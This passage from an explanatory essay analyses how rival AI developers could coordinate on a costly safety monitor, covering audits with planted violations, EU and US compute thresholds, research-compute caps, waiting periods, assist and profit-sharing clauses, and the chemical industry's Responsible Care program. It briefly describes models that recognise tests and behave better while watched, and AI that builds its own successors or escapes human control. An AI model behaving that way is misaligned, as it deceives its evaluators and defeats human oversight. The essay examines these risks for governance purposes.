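A developer that knows the test can prepare for it without becoming safer. If the auditor plants the same 50 forbidden actions every month, A can build a monitor that recognizes those 50 and little else. The auditor could keep the actions secret, but then outsiders can't check the test. EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, said repeatable tests matter as well as access. A reasonable compromise is to publish the method, create new examples for each round and release them afterwards.

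Models can also recognize a test and behave better than usual, which Apollo calls evaluation awareness. If a test normally catches 80 percent of dangerous models, but half of the models it would catch recognize it and behave well, it catches only 40 percent. Testing A's monitor largely avoids this problem because the evaluator supplies the bad behavior. The company can still behave differently when tested, for instance by turning on the monitor the day before an announced inspection. Embedded evaluators with continuous access to the monitor's records make that much harder.

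The pass mark may end up at the level the least willing member will accept. Suppose A and B would accept a monitor that takes 5 percent of compute, but C will accept only 1 percent. At m = 5, a pact on the stricter standard is worthwhile only if all three join, so C can veto it. At m = 3, A and B would each gain about 1 unit by adopting the stricter standard without C, even after accounting for the compute the monitor uses, so C's refusal would matter less. In a more decisive race, A and B may have to accept a low mark at first and agree on a date to raise it.

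Finally, an auditor may depend on the company it audits. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in that company or depend on it financially. But a developer can put pressure on an auditor without owning any of it, by choosing the auditor, paying it and controlling its access. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses use AI, which gives it reasons to stay on good terms with AI companies. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's work for OpenAI looks much like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, which Goodfire reportedly turned down.

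A, B and C could reduce this dependence by paying into a common fund and letting an independent board assign the auditors. An auditor with three equal clients would lose a third of its income if one dropped it after a bad report, but would lose none if it were paid from the common fund. The board would also need to guarantee auditors access for a fixed period, because a developer that can't cut an auditor's pay could still deny it access.

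## Setting compute thresholds, caps and waiting periods

A law can bind companies that opt out of voluntary audits. Most proposed laws for pacing AI either rely on counting compute or restrict how developers may use it.

A compute threshold determines which developers must bear a safety cost. For example, any developer that trains a model with more than a set amount of compute might have to run A's safeguard. A cap limits how much compute a developer may use for research that makes AI more capable. A waiting period bars developers from using a new model in that research for a set time after training.

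Of the three, only the compute threshold suits a modest safety overhead, because once a developer has put its 5 percent toward safety, it can go as fast as it likes. Caps and waiting periods are meant to slow development. A cap of 95 percent would leave room for A's safeguard, but it wouldn't show whether A used the other 5 percent for anything useful.

### The thresholds in force

Laws measure training compute in floating-point operations, or FLOP, the individual calculations that chips perform. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would take 29 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP.

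The European Union's AI Act uses that figure. The act presumes that a general-purpose model above it has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses a systemic risk. Under Article 51, which activeMind.legal reproduces, the European Commission can also designate a model below the figure as posing a systemic risk, and can change the figure. A developer may contest the presumption by showing that its model's capabilities pose no such risk, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

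California's Senate Bill 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times as high, and applies its main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, is similar but does not take effect until January 2027.

| | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Over 10²⁵ FLOP | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Over 10²⁶ FLOP |
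| Revenue test | None | Over $500 million | Over $500 million |
| Main duties | Notify the Commission; keep the model safe and secure | Publish and follow a safety framework; report serious incidents | Much the same as California |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

No federal law sets a comparable threshold, and at the end of November Amodei was still outlining what such a law might contain. A Biden administration export rule used a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, but the Trump administration withdrew it in 2025. Mills (2026) reported in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill in September 2026 with fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day, or up to about $91 million for a violation that lasts a year.

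The number of models these laws cover is uncertain because many developers don't publish their training compute. In a list that ends around mid-2025, Epoch AI identified 33 models from 12 developers that were trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and could not rule out another 22. Only two of the 33, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, were estimated to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP, and the estimate for Claude was speculative. The largest training runs have probably grown about tenfold since then, so the newest models from all the leading American developers are likely to exceed California's threshold.

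### Whether the fines are large enough

Even if regulators catch every cheat, a fine at m = 5 must cost A more than the 13 units it gains by skipping its safeguard, or over 14 percent of what a complying developer expects to win. Suppose revenue is a fair measure of what a developer wins. If the Commission imposed its largest fine, 3 percent of annual revenue, every year that A cheated, the fine would be about a fifth of the amount needed to deter A. If the Commission fined A only once, and A expected to win the equivalent of ten years' revenue, the fine would be about a fiftieth of the amount needed.

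The European fine could work in a less decisive race. At m = 1, A needs a push of only about 0.7 units, or 0.8 percent of what it expects to win. A single fine of 3 percent of annual revenue exceeds that if detection is certain and A expects to win less than about four years' revenue.

A company with Anthropic's compute budget would save roughly $2 billion a year by skipping the safeguard. The European fine exceeds that only if the company's revenue is above $67 billion. Google's parent, Alphabet, had revenue of about $400 billion in 2025 and could face a fine of $12 billion if the Commission counted the whole group. California's $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of revenue for the smallest developer covered by the main duties and a negligible share for the largest.

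The Commission can impose a stronger penalty than the fine by restricting access to the European market. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that it has had this power, and the power to evaluate models before release, since August 2, 2026. If Europe supplied a fifth of A's expected winnings (an invented figure), losing that market would reduce those winnings by about 18 units. The threat of this loss would deter A at m = 5 if the chance of detection were above 72 percent.

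Detection of violations is weaker than the penalties for them. The European Commission's *Article 101* allows the same 3 percent fine for withholding documents, giving misleading information or refusing access to a model, so refusing an inspection doesn't protect a developer from a large fine. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. But an open letter summarized by Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, warned that the most demanding duties still depend on what developers report about themselves, and called for the EU to build the capacity to check their claims, including those about compute.

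### Why regulators count compute

Regulators would prefer to measure a model's dangerous capabilities directly, but nobody can do this before the model exists. A developer does know roughly how much compute a training run will use before it starts, based on the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run. Compute also predicts performance fairly well, and Epoch AI cites its link to benchmark scores as one reason governments use it to identify models of interest.

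Few companies can afford enough chips to exceed a compute threshold, so the threshold exempts universities and small firms. It also leaves regulators with few companies to inspect.

Outsiders can estimate compute only roughly. Epoch AI has a method for inferring a model's compute from its benchmark scores. When it tested the method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were wrong by an average factor of 2.2. Its estimate for Claude 3 Opus is 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so with an error of that size, the true figure could be below the European threshold. Regulators therefore need the developer's own records and a way to check them.

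### What weakens a compute threshold

Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute. If the compute required halved every year, a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would need only 10²⁵ in a little over three years. A fixed threshold would then no longer cover some models as capable as the ones it was written for.

As training budgets grow, more ordinary models exceed the compute threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* estimates that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. Many of these will be far from the frontier, and their developers will bear a safety cost that does little to reduce racing among the leaders.

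A threshold set relative to the largest known training run would avoid some of this. Frontier training compute doubles every 5.2 months, so a threshold that covered every run within a factor of four of the largest would catch developers up to about ten months behind. Missing even one close rival can make the arrangement fail, because the minimum coalition at m = 5 is all three developers.

Another problem is that training thresholds don't count compute spent after training. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, gain capability from this compute, so Epoch AI declined to infer their training compute from their scores.

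Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, passes on capability for a fraction of the original compute, so a capable model can fall below a compute threshold. According to Technology's Legal Edge, the EU's guidelines partly address this by counting a smaller variant as a general-purpose model if the larger model it came from was one, though that status alone brings only the basic duties. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues argue in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that US rules would also slow Chinese companies, because those companies distill American models.

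A developer might also split one large run into several smaller ones, or rent chips through another company. The AI Act counts the cumulative compute used to train a model, so splitting avoids the threshold only if the regulator can't see all the runs.

A modest duty gives the leaders little reason to evade the threshold by training smaller models. A developer planning a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have to cut it by 90 percent to escape a 10²⁶ threshold, equivalent to a delay of about 20 months, while A's safeguard takes 13 days. Only a developer just over the threshold, for instance at 1.03 × 10²⁶, would do better by trimming its run. A heavier duty gives developers more reason to evade, so the weaknesses of compute thresholds matter more when governments use them to slow development.

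### Capping research compute

Under Larsen and Dean's proposed 15 percent cap, developers can still use all their chips. Larsen and Dean give a milder hypothetical example in which capabilities research falls from 64 to 19 percent of compute, the share serving customers rises from 19 to 51 percent, and safeguard classifiers and other research each rise from 4 to 11 percent. Because the developer sells more of its existing models, a cap may cost less than the delay suggests, although prices would probably fall if every company did the same.

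Enforcing the cap requires detailed records. Under Larsen and Dean's plan, each company would log every job on its chips, including who ran it, for how long and on what data. People and AI classifiers would then sort the jobs into capabilities research and everything else. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had not counted as capabilities research. An outside auditor would check the result.

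Capabilities research is hard to define because some safety work also makes models more useful. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would rather count a harmless project than miss one that speeds up AI. The simplest definition would count everything an AI company does, but that would punish safety research, so they exempt some kinds of work and accept that companies will try to relabel projects to fit the exemptions.

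Larsen and Dean think stronger auditing could hold the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that means 6 percent of all compute, a company with a 15 percent cap could secretly use 21 percent. Its research compute would be 40 percent greater than an honest rival's, equivalent to a lead of about three months. This error is also larger than the amount of compute A's safeguard uses, so compute totals alone can't prove that A is running it.

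The records would still help an auditor check a safeguard, because A could run its monitor on every chip the auditor knew about and switch it off on the others. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) describes hidden compute of this kind as the main way to defeat almost any pacing rule, including rules that never mention compute. An auditor checking A's safeguard therefore needs a complete inventory of A's chips as well as a test of the monitor.

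### Waiting periods

Amodei proposed legislation with an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could increase substantially. The rule would apply to frontier models with "significantly greater capabilities". It aims to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors without human intervention or understanding. A waiting period limits how quickly each generation of models can speed up work on the next. A ban on all AI help would be hard to define because developers have long used models for routine research tasks.

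Anthropic's 14-day experiment covers each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", according to the text quoted in Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). Amodei said the period could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

The running example suggests why a company might accept a 14-day wait on its own but want a law for a 60-day one. Suppose a wait delays A by the same number of days, which is close to Lifland's estimate for the full automation of AI research. At m = 5, a 14-day delay lowers A's chance of winning from 33 to 28 percent, about the same drop as from A's safeguard. A 60-day delay lowers it to 14 percent, and a 90-day delay to 8 percent. If the rule covers all three developers, each keeps its 33 percent chance.

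Häggström considers the 14-day offer hopelessly small. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a dangerous level of capability, so the waits would total only 84 days. Lifland calls waiting periods promising and sees value in practicing the technique, but wants them longer than 90 days.

Developers could evade the waiting period as worded. A developer might release a series of small improvements, none "significantly" better than the last. It could also sell a new model to an outside firm that did AI research with it and passed back the results, or use a rival's newly released model for its own research. Lifland concludes that auditors would need the same compute records to enforce a waiting period as to enforce a cap, because they must know which model every internal job uses.

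In their LessWrong post *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge caps to be about as good as waiting periods or slightly better. A cap slows research immediately, while a waiting period has more lasting, structural benefits. They therefore favor combining the two if politics allows, and otherwise pushing for whichever is clearly more feasible.

### Caps or safety cases

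Many people in the industry would rather tie restrictions to evidence about each model. A developer would present a safety case, an argument that its model will not cause serious harm or escape human control. If outside auditors were not convinced, development would stop until the developer answered their concerns. Amodei supports a related approach, in which the government could block models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety and security.

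The AI Futures Project prefers a cap, a waiting period or both. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) argues that blocking dangerous models ignores other sources of danger. Thieves can steal a company's research methods even if it never deploys the model, so a developer with poor security may create a danger long before it has to submit a safety case. Slowing development may also take longer than expected, so it is unwise to wait until the danger is close.

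Westover's other main objection is that nobody knows how to show convincingly that a highly capable model is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgment while under heavy commercial pressure to approve models. Companies might then carry on as before, but with official approval. Vague standards would also let auditors favor one company over another, or halt development for so long that an adversary took the lead.

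Timing also matters for coordination. Rivals have little reason to believe a promise to stop when things become dangerous, because making it requires no sacrifice today. A company that cuts its research compute now is easier to trust because others can see what it is giving up. Westover's preferred stopgap, which is far more drastic than Amodei's plan, could include a six-month waiting period, or a limit on research compute at 10 percent of the amount companies spend at the end of 2026, or even at zero.

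These criticisms of safety cases are persuasive, but a cap restrains careful and reckless developers equally, and a company can comply with it while running no safeguards. Regulators can also get the size of a cap badly wrong, because the right size depends on how much danger a given amount of research creates. Westover accepts that risk assessment should guide the pace, and objects mainly to making everything depend on it while the science is immature.

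A rule for A's safeguard needs only a shared test of whether the monitor catches planted violations, because whether a monitor works is a much narrower question than whether a model is safe. The rule doesn't require a full safety case or a cap.

### Weak rules on the wrong firm

A threshold also has to put the duty on the right company. General-purpose developers sell their models to specialists, who adapt them for uses such as medicine or law. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) show that a weak rule that applies only to the specialists can make the final product less safe.

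In this model, a regulator sets minimum safety levels. The general developer builds in some safety, and the specialist may add more. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two firms share the revenue. Each further increase in safety costs a firm more than the last.

In a simple case of their formulas, the general developer and the specialist each receive 1 unit of revenue for every unit of safety in the final product, and each pays the square of the safety it adds. Without rules, each adds 0.5 and earns 0.75. If the law requires the specialist's product to have a safety level of at least 0.9, the general developer can add nothing and leave the specialist to reach 0.9 alone. Safety then falls from 1.0 to 0.9, the general developer's profit rises to 0.9, and the specialist's profit falls to 0.09.

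| Rule | Safety the general developer adds | Final safety | General developer earns | Specialist earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Specialist must reach 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| General developer must reach 0.6, specialist 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

In this case, a minimum between 0.75 and 1.0 lowers safety, because it is weaker than what the firms would have done voluntarily but high enough for the general developer to rely on. Rules for both firms can make the product safer and both firms richer, as in the last row, because each firm wants the other to add more safety and the law commits them both to doing so.

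This example assumes that the firms split revenue equally, while Laufer and colleagues also let them bargain over the split. They found the backfiring effect across a wide range of settings, provided that the general developer would invest something in safety even without rules and the specialist would make a profit. But the model assumes that customers pay for safety and that firms always obey the rules. Its basic version also has only one general developer, so it doesn't include a race.

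The compute thresholds in Europe, California and New York put duties on the companies that build the models, which avoids the backfiring case. The duty to maintain A's safeguard can realistically fall only on A, since a hospital that uses A's model can't monitor the agents inside A's offices.

### The price of compute

Governments could also influence safety by taxing or subsidizing compute. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager asked when a higher compute price makes developers safer. Each developer in their model buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning equals its share of total performance, and a disaster leaves every developer without the prize.

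The model measures safety by the odds that a developer avoids causing a disaster. These odds are proportional to

(safety compute)^α × (performance compute)^(−θβ).

α measures how effectively compute increases safety, β measures how effectively it increases performance, and θ measures how much harder a more capable system is to make safe. For identical developers, a higher price improves safety only if θ is greater than α/β.

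Doubling both kinds of compute shows why. Let α and β both be 0.5, so the dividing line is θ = 1. At θ = 0.5, doubling improves the odds of safety by 19 percent, so expensive compute would make developers less safe. At θ = 2, doubling worsens the odds by 29 percent because performance outgrows the ability to control it, so expensive compute would make developers safer.

If a government subsidizes one developer's compute heavily enough, rivals can hardly compete, and that developer can spend generously on safety. In the model, a large enough subsidy can make disaster as unlikely as the government wishes, but a smaller one can increase the danger. Making one company unbeatable also creates other problems that the model does not include.

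A tax on all compute also makes safety work more expensive, while a cap restricts only capabilities research. In the formula, reducing performance compute improves the odds for any positive θ, as long as safety compute doesn't fall. In Larsen and Dean's example, capabilities research falls from 64 to 19 percent and other research rises from 4 to 11 percent. With α and β at 0.5 and θ at 1, that shift would triple the odds of avoiding a disaster if all of that other research were safety work. The exponents are illustrative, and Jensen and his co-authors note that there is far less research on how safety improves with compute than on how performance does.

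The model is also limited by its assumptions that developers know each other's position exactly, that compute is the only input, and that the value of the prize doesn't depend on how capable the winner's system is. No developer can enter the race or leave it completely, so the model cannot show what happens if expensive compute drives weaker developers out.

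## Using merger, assist and profit-sharing clauses

Merger, assist and profit-sharing clauses reduce what A loses by falling behind, whereas pledges, audits and compute rules aim to make A's rivals bear the same safety cost as A. In the running example, if a losing developer received 80 units of the 300-unit prize instead of nothing, A would lose less from the safeguard's 13-day delay, even if B and C skipped their safeguards.

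An assist clause is a promise to stop competing with a rival that is close to a stated goal, and to help it instead. A profit-sharing clause requires the winner to share part of its winnings. A merger puts rivals under one owner, who doesn't care which of them finishes first.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

The best-known assist clause is in OpenAI's 2018 charter. OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI left the details to "case-by-case agreements", so the charter doesn't specify who would judge the odds, what help OpenAI would give or whether it would get anything in return.

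Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, made preserving the clause his top safety demand when Microsoft invested in 2019, according to Tech Brew's summary of reporting by *The New Yorker*. As the deal closed, he discovered that Microsoft had obtained the power to block any merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled, in a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*. Despite this veto, OpenAI could still have stopped competing or lent its staff to a rival.

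OpenAI continued to cite the clause in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which listed it and a cap on shareholders' returns as ways the company's structure encouraged a good outcome.

Leading developers have discussed a merger at least once, though for a different reason. Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI's Board Approached Anthropic About Merger* that, after firing Altman in November 2023, OpenAI's board approached Anthropic's head, Amodei, about combining the two companies, as part of an effort to persuade him to replace Altman. The idea "didn't get very far", Palazzolo wrote in *Anthropic Goes It Alone*.

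### What is still in force

OpenAI's for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation (PBC) in October 2025. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the corporation to publish the charter, described there as "the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". The agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing, and a San Francisco court settles disputes.

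Six months later, Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, set out five principles for OpenAI, none of which includes the promise to stop competing. In the closest passage, Altman predicts periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before proceeding. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside. In a June policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) named the five principles as its guide, without the charter's promise.

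However, Altman did not withdraw the charter or say that the principles replaced it, and he said he would be open about when and why OpenAI's principles change. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed the restructuring, reported that the charter was still on OpenAI's website in September with the clause intact. The coalition found little public sign of how OpenAI now regards the promise in that clause, and OpenAI has not shown that it could keep it. The coalition asked the company to confirm in its first annual report whether the promise stands, and to describe any preparations for keeping it.

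The promise probably has little legal force. The coalition reads the California agreement as requiring OpenAI to adopt the charter's principles, and the words "will use" give that reading some support. But the only explicit duty is to publish the document, and OpenAI might satisfy it by publishing an edited version. A rival seeking help is not a party to the agreement, so it probably couldn't sue.

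### The clause as a contract

If Anthropic asked OpenAI to honor the clause, OpenAI's directors would presumably judge the request, and they have a conflict of interest. Nine of the 11 directors of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review from October 2026. The two exceptions are Zico Kolter, who chairs the nonprofit's safety committee, and Paul Christiano, who described the alignment tax in his 2019 talk.

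The condition about the odds may already hold. Not For Private Gain cites an August interview in which Altman said he expected OpenAI to have a system he would call AGI by the end of the year. If the leading American developers are only a few months apart, several of OpenAI's rivals probably have a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The dispute would then be about which developer is closest, and OpenAI could always claim that it is. The charter also gives no rule for choosing between two rivals that both qualify.

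Another OpenAI contract term would have ended Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). The clause appears to have ended in April 2026, before anyone had to apply it, so it gives little guidance on how to settle such a dispute.

"Safety-conscious" is just as hard to apply, since a developer can always find fault with a rival's safety work. Developers could replace the term with a shared test and count any project that passes. They could also let an outside evaluator estimate which project is closest.

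OpenAI's duties to its shareholders depend on whether its directors classify standing aside as a safety decision or a business decision. A public benefit corporation must consider interests beyond those of its shareholders, but its board decides how to weigh them (Claims Journal, 2026). For safety and security decisions, however, OpenAI's agreement with California allows directors to consider only the mission. Not For Private Gain's *November update* confirms that the company's certificate of incorporation contains the same rule. The directors can therefore cite shareholders' losses as a reason to refuse only if standing aside is a business decision. OpenAI has not published how it distinguishes the two.

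*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) gives a reason to expect the second answer. It compares the legal structures of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and concludes that all three favor money over mission when the two conflict.

Even an honest laggard would be reluctant to admit that the trigger had been met. At m = 5, a developer three months behind two equal rivals has an 8 percent chance of winning, worth about 24 units if we ignore the risk of disaster. If it is six months behind, the chance is 1.5 percent, worth less than 5 units. A laggard therefore gives up the least by honoring an assist clause when it is too far behind to put much pressure on the leader. A guaranteed payment of 24 units would compensate the developer three months behind for stopping, but OpenAI's charter doesn't provide for one.

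### Whether a promised rescue calms the race

An assist clause can make the leader more careful because the leader no longer has to stay ahead of the developer that stops competing. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, when a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, the leader's safety level equals its gap over the next team. If the second team is 0.1 behind the leader and the third is 0.4 behind, the leader runs a 90 percent risk of disaster. If the second team then stops competing, the gap grows to 0.4 and the risk falls to 60 percent.

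The same promise makes reaching the trigger first more valuable, because the developer that does so gains a rival's help and loses a competitor. Developers may therefore race toward the trigger. If only A has made the promise, B and C have a new reason to hurry, while A gets nothing in return.

A strict safety condition could offset this effect. Suppose A has a one-in-three chance of becoming the developer that others assist, and loses its claim to that help if it skips its safeguard. Even if the others were certain to detect the skip, the help would have to be worth more than 39 units to A to outweigh the 13 units it gains by skipping at m = 5.

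### Sharing the prize

Profit sharing can work without anyone detecting a breach. Suppose the winner puts a share w of the prize into a common pool, which A, B and C split equally. (Here w is the pooled share, not the share of A's future used to calculate detection lags.) If all three run the safeguard, each expects 0.300 V whatever the size of the pool, because each is equally likely to win. If A alone skips at m = 5, it has a 39.3 percent chance of winning and the chance of avoiding disaster is 86.7 percent, so A expects

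0.867 × [0.393 × (1 − w) + 0.333 × w] V.

With no pool, A's payoff from skipping the safeguard is 0.340 V, as before. If the whole prize goes into the pool, the payoff is 0.289 V, because A gains nothing from its better odds of winning but still bears the extra risk of disaster. The payoff falls to 0.300 V when w, the pooled share, is about 78 percent. Above that share, A does better by running the safeguard whatever B and C do. Counting the running cost raises the necessary share to 85 percent.

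Profit sharing is a drastic measure for such a small cost. A 78 percent pool leaves the winner with 143 units and each loser with 78, to protect a safeguard that costs each developer 1 unit to run. The pool also weakens the reward for better products and other useful work, and a weak developer could rely on its rivals' success for income. The required pool grows with the decisiveness of the race, from 45 percent at m = 2 to 95 percent at m = 20.

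A modest penalty lowers the share considerably. The table gives the smallest share that works at m = 5.

| Expected penalty for skipping | Share to pool | Share to pool, counting the running cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 85% |
| 3 units | 59% | 65% |
| 6 units | 39% | 46% |
| 9 units | 20% | 26% |
| 12 units | Under 1% | 7% |

Each unit of expected penalty replaces about 6.5 percentage points of pooling. For example, a fine of 12 units with a 50 percent chance of detection (an expected penalty of 6 units) cuts the share that must be pooled from 78 to 39 percent. Pooling is therefore most useful as a supplement when developers can't agree on a large enough fine.

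The members would also have to agree on how to measure the prize. Lévesque cites a securities filing in which Anthropic reported an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026. A pool based on annual profits would have collected nothing from Anthropic, even though the company was growing quickly.

### The windfall clause

Under a windfall clause, developers promise to donate much of their profits to good causes if those profits are extremely large. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed it in 2020, mainly to spread the benefits of AI. Bova and colleagues then added it to Armstrong's model to see whether it would also make a race safer.

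A profit-sharing clause encourages firms to choose safety over speed only if they value the donations it requires. A firm that values them loses less when a rival wins, because the rival's donations also go to causes the firm supports. If a firm doesn't value them, the clause reduces the prize for winning but doesn't change the firm's choice between speed and safety.

In their main example, two firms with capabilities ranging from 0 to 2 regard a rival's victory as half as bad as a disaster. The table applies their formulas to firms that value a donated dollar at 80 or 60 cents. A firm that wins safely with no clause gets a payoff of 1.

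| Share of the prize pledged | Risk of disaster (80 cents) | Expected payoff (80 cents) | Risk of disaster (60 cents) | Expected payoff (60 cents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 0.578 | 23% | 0.578 |
| Half | 13% | 0.672 | 15% | 0.575 |
| All | 0% | 0.800 | 0% | 0.600 |

If the firms value a donated dollar at 60 cents, pledging half the prize leaves them slightly worse off, but pledging all of it leaves them better off because it removes the risk entirely. They would refuse the full pledge if they valued a donated dollar at less than about 58 cents. With three firms, this threshold falls to 46 cents because the race is more dangerous, so each firm gains more from safety.

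Bova and colleagues think firms might accept such a large pledge early on, when a windfall seems remote and the promise costs little in expected revenue. Once capabilities are known, a smaller pledge can be enough. Suppose the leader would otherwise run a 40 percent risk of disaster and values a donated dollar at 60 cents. Pledging 53 percent of the prize makes full safety its best choice and raises its expected payoff from 0.60 to 0.79. But a leader so far ahead that it would be fully safe anyway would only lose by signing. Enforcement is also uncertain, because a firm with a windfall may be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings.

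The clause is less promising for A's safeguard. At m = 5, before counting the running cost, the pledge would have to reach 67 percent if A valued a donated dollar at 60 cents, and 92 percent if A valued it at 10 cents. Most shareholders' valuations are probably closer to 10 cents.

OpenAI's cap on shareholders' returns was a single company's real-world measure similar to the windfall clause. The company said that without a cap it might try to "capture value without bound" and deploy something catastrophically dangerous. The 2025 restructuring removed the cap. Two months later, according to Claims Journal, the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank finalized a $41 billion investment in OpenAI. Limits on profit may drive investors away from developers that need such sums, long before there is any windfall to share.

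### Cross-shareholdings and mergers

Developers' owners could share the prize by exchanging shares. If each group of owners held 26 percent of each rival and kept 48 percent of its own company, this would have the same effect as a 78 percent pool. Smaller stakes would also help. If A's owners held 10 percent of each rival, they would gain about 7 units when A skipped the safeguard, instead of 12, before counting the running cost. But managers whose pay depends only on A's success would still want A to win, so their pay would have to reflect the rivals' results too.

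Rival developers must also hold stakes in each other. Microsoft held roughly 27 percent of OpenAI after the restructuring, according to Dev Newsletter's *State of OpenAI 2026* (2026). That gives Microsoft a reason to welcome OpenAI's success, but OpenAI gets no share if Microsoft's own models win. OpenAI has reportedly proposed that AI companies give the US government a 5 percent stake, but this would not give any developer a stake in its rivals.

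A full merger removes the contest between its members. If A, B and C had one owner, dropping all three safeguards would reduce that owner's expected winnings by 30 units and save only 3 in running costs, so the owner would keep the safeguards without any pact.

If only A and B merged and kept separate projects, their joint gain from skipping the safeguard would fall to about 2 units, but C would still gain 13. If they combined their compute in one project, it would be about six months ahead of C and have a 97 percent chance of winning at m = 5. If only this project ran the safeguard, its chance would fall to 96 percent, a smaller loss than the protection is worth. This merger would work by creating a clear leader, although competition authorities might block it.

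Merging also removes independent checks. Suppose three separate safety teams each have a 50 percent chance of noticing a dangerous flaw that all their models share. If their chances are independent, at least one team notices it 87.5 percent of the time, while a single merged team notices it half the time. Separate companies can also test each other's models, and a researcher who thinks one company is careless can move to another. Altman and Brockman wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". A merger would give up these protections, even though an expected penalty of slightly more than 13 units could secure the same safeguard.

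## Testing the answer against other industries

In the running example, an agreement on a modest safeguard works only if nearly every close rival joins, cheating is detected quickly, and the penalty exceeds the gain from cheating. Companies in other industries have also faced safety or environmental costs that their rivals might skip. Six of their agreements give a rough test of these requirements, although none involved a race for a single prize.

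### Chemical makers and Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The disaster damaged the whole chemical industry's reputation, and favorable opinion of chemical companies in the United States fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. In October 1989 the main US trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted Responsible Care, a set of ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices. Every member had to take part.

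The codes let each company decide how much to spend. One called for "ongoing reduction" of waste but didn't say by how much, so a company could comply by phasing out a toxic solvent or by using less office paper. Companies graded their own progress once a year. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it expelled none in the program's first decade.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, by King and Lenox, compared members with non-members using emissions reports from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996. About 130 of some 1,500 firms were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, and they owned roughly a third of the plants. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity and estimated what a plant of a given size and type would normally emit. The firms that joined were larger and better known than the rest, and polluted more than expected.

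Emissions fell across the industry, but members contributed less than their share of the improvement. In the main comparison of firms, the yearly rate of reduction rose after 1990 by about 11 percentage points among non-members but only 2 among members. Members also improved more slowly relative to similar plants, though this gap was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms. They concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit penalties.

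Firms chose whether to join, so comparing members with nonmembers could mislead. If companies that found pollution hard to cut were also keener to join, members would look worse even if the program helped them. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to remove this bias by predicting membership from conditions at a firm's other plants. Local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey, for example, might lead Dow to join, but it shouldn't directly change what a Dow plant in Louisiana emits. Across 2,735 plants, they found no reduction in pollution after adjusting for plant size, and in several versions of the analysis, members' toxic air pollution rose by 7 to 9 percent relative to comparable plants.

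The program seems to have done better on accidents than on emissions. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a 69 percent reduction. A different statistical method gave only 0.66, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The program may have done better on accidents because a company that prevents an explosion saves its own plant, while its neighbors bear most of the harm from routine emissions.

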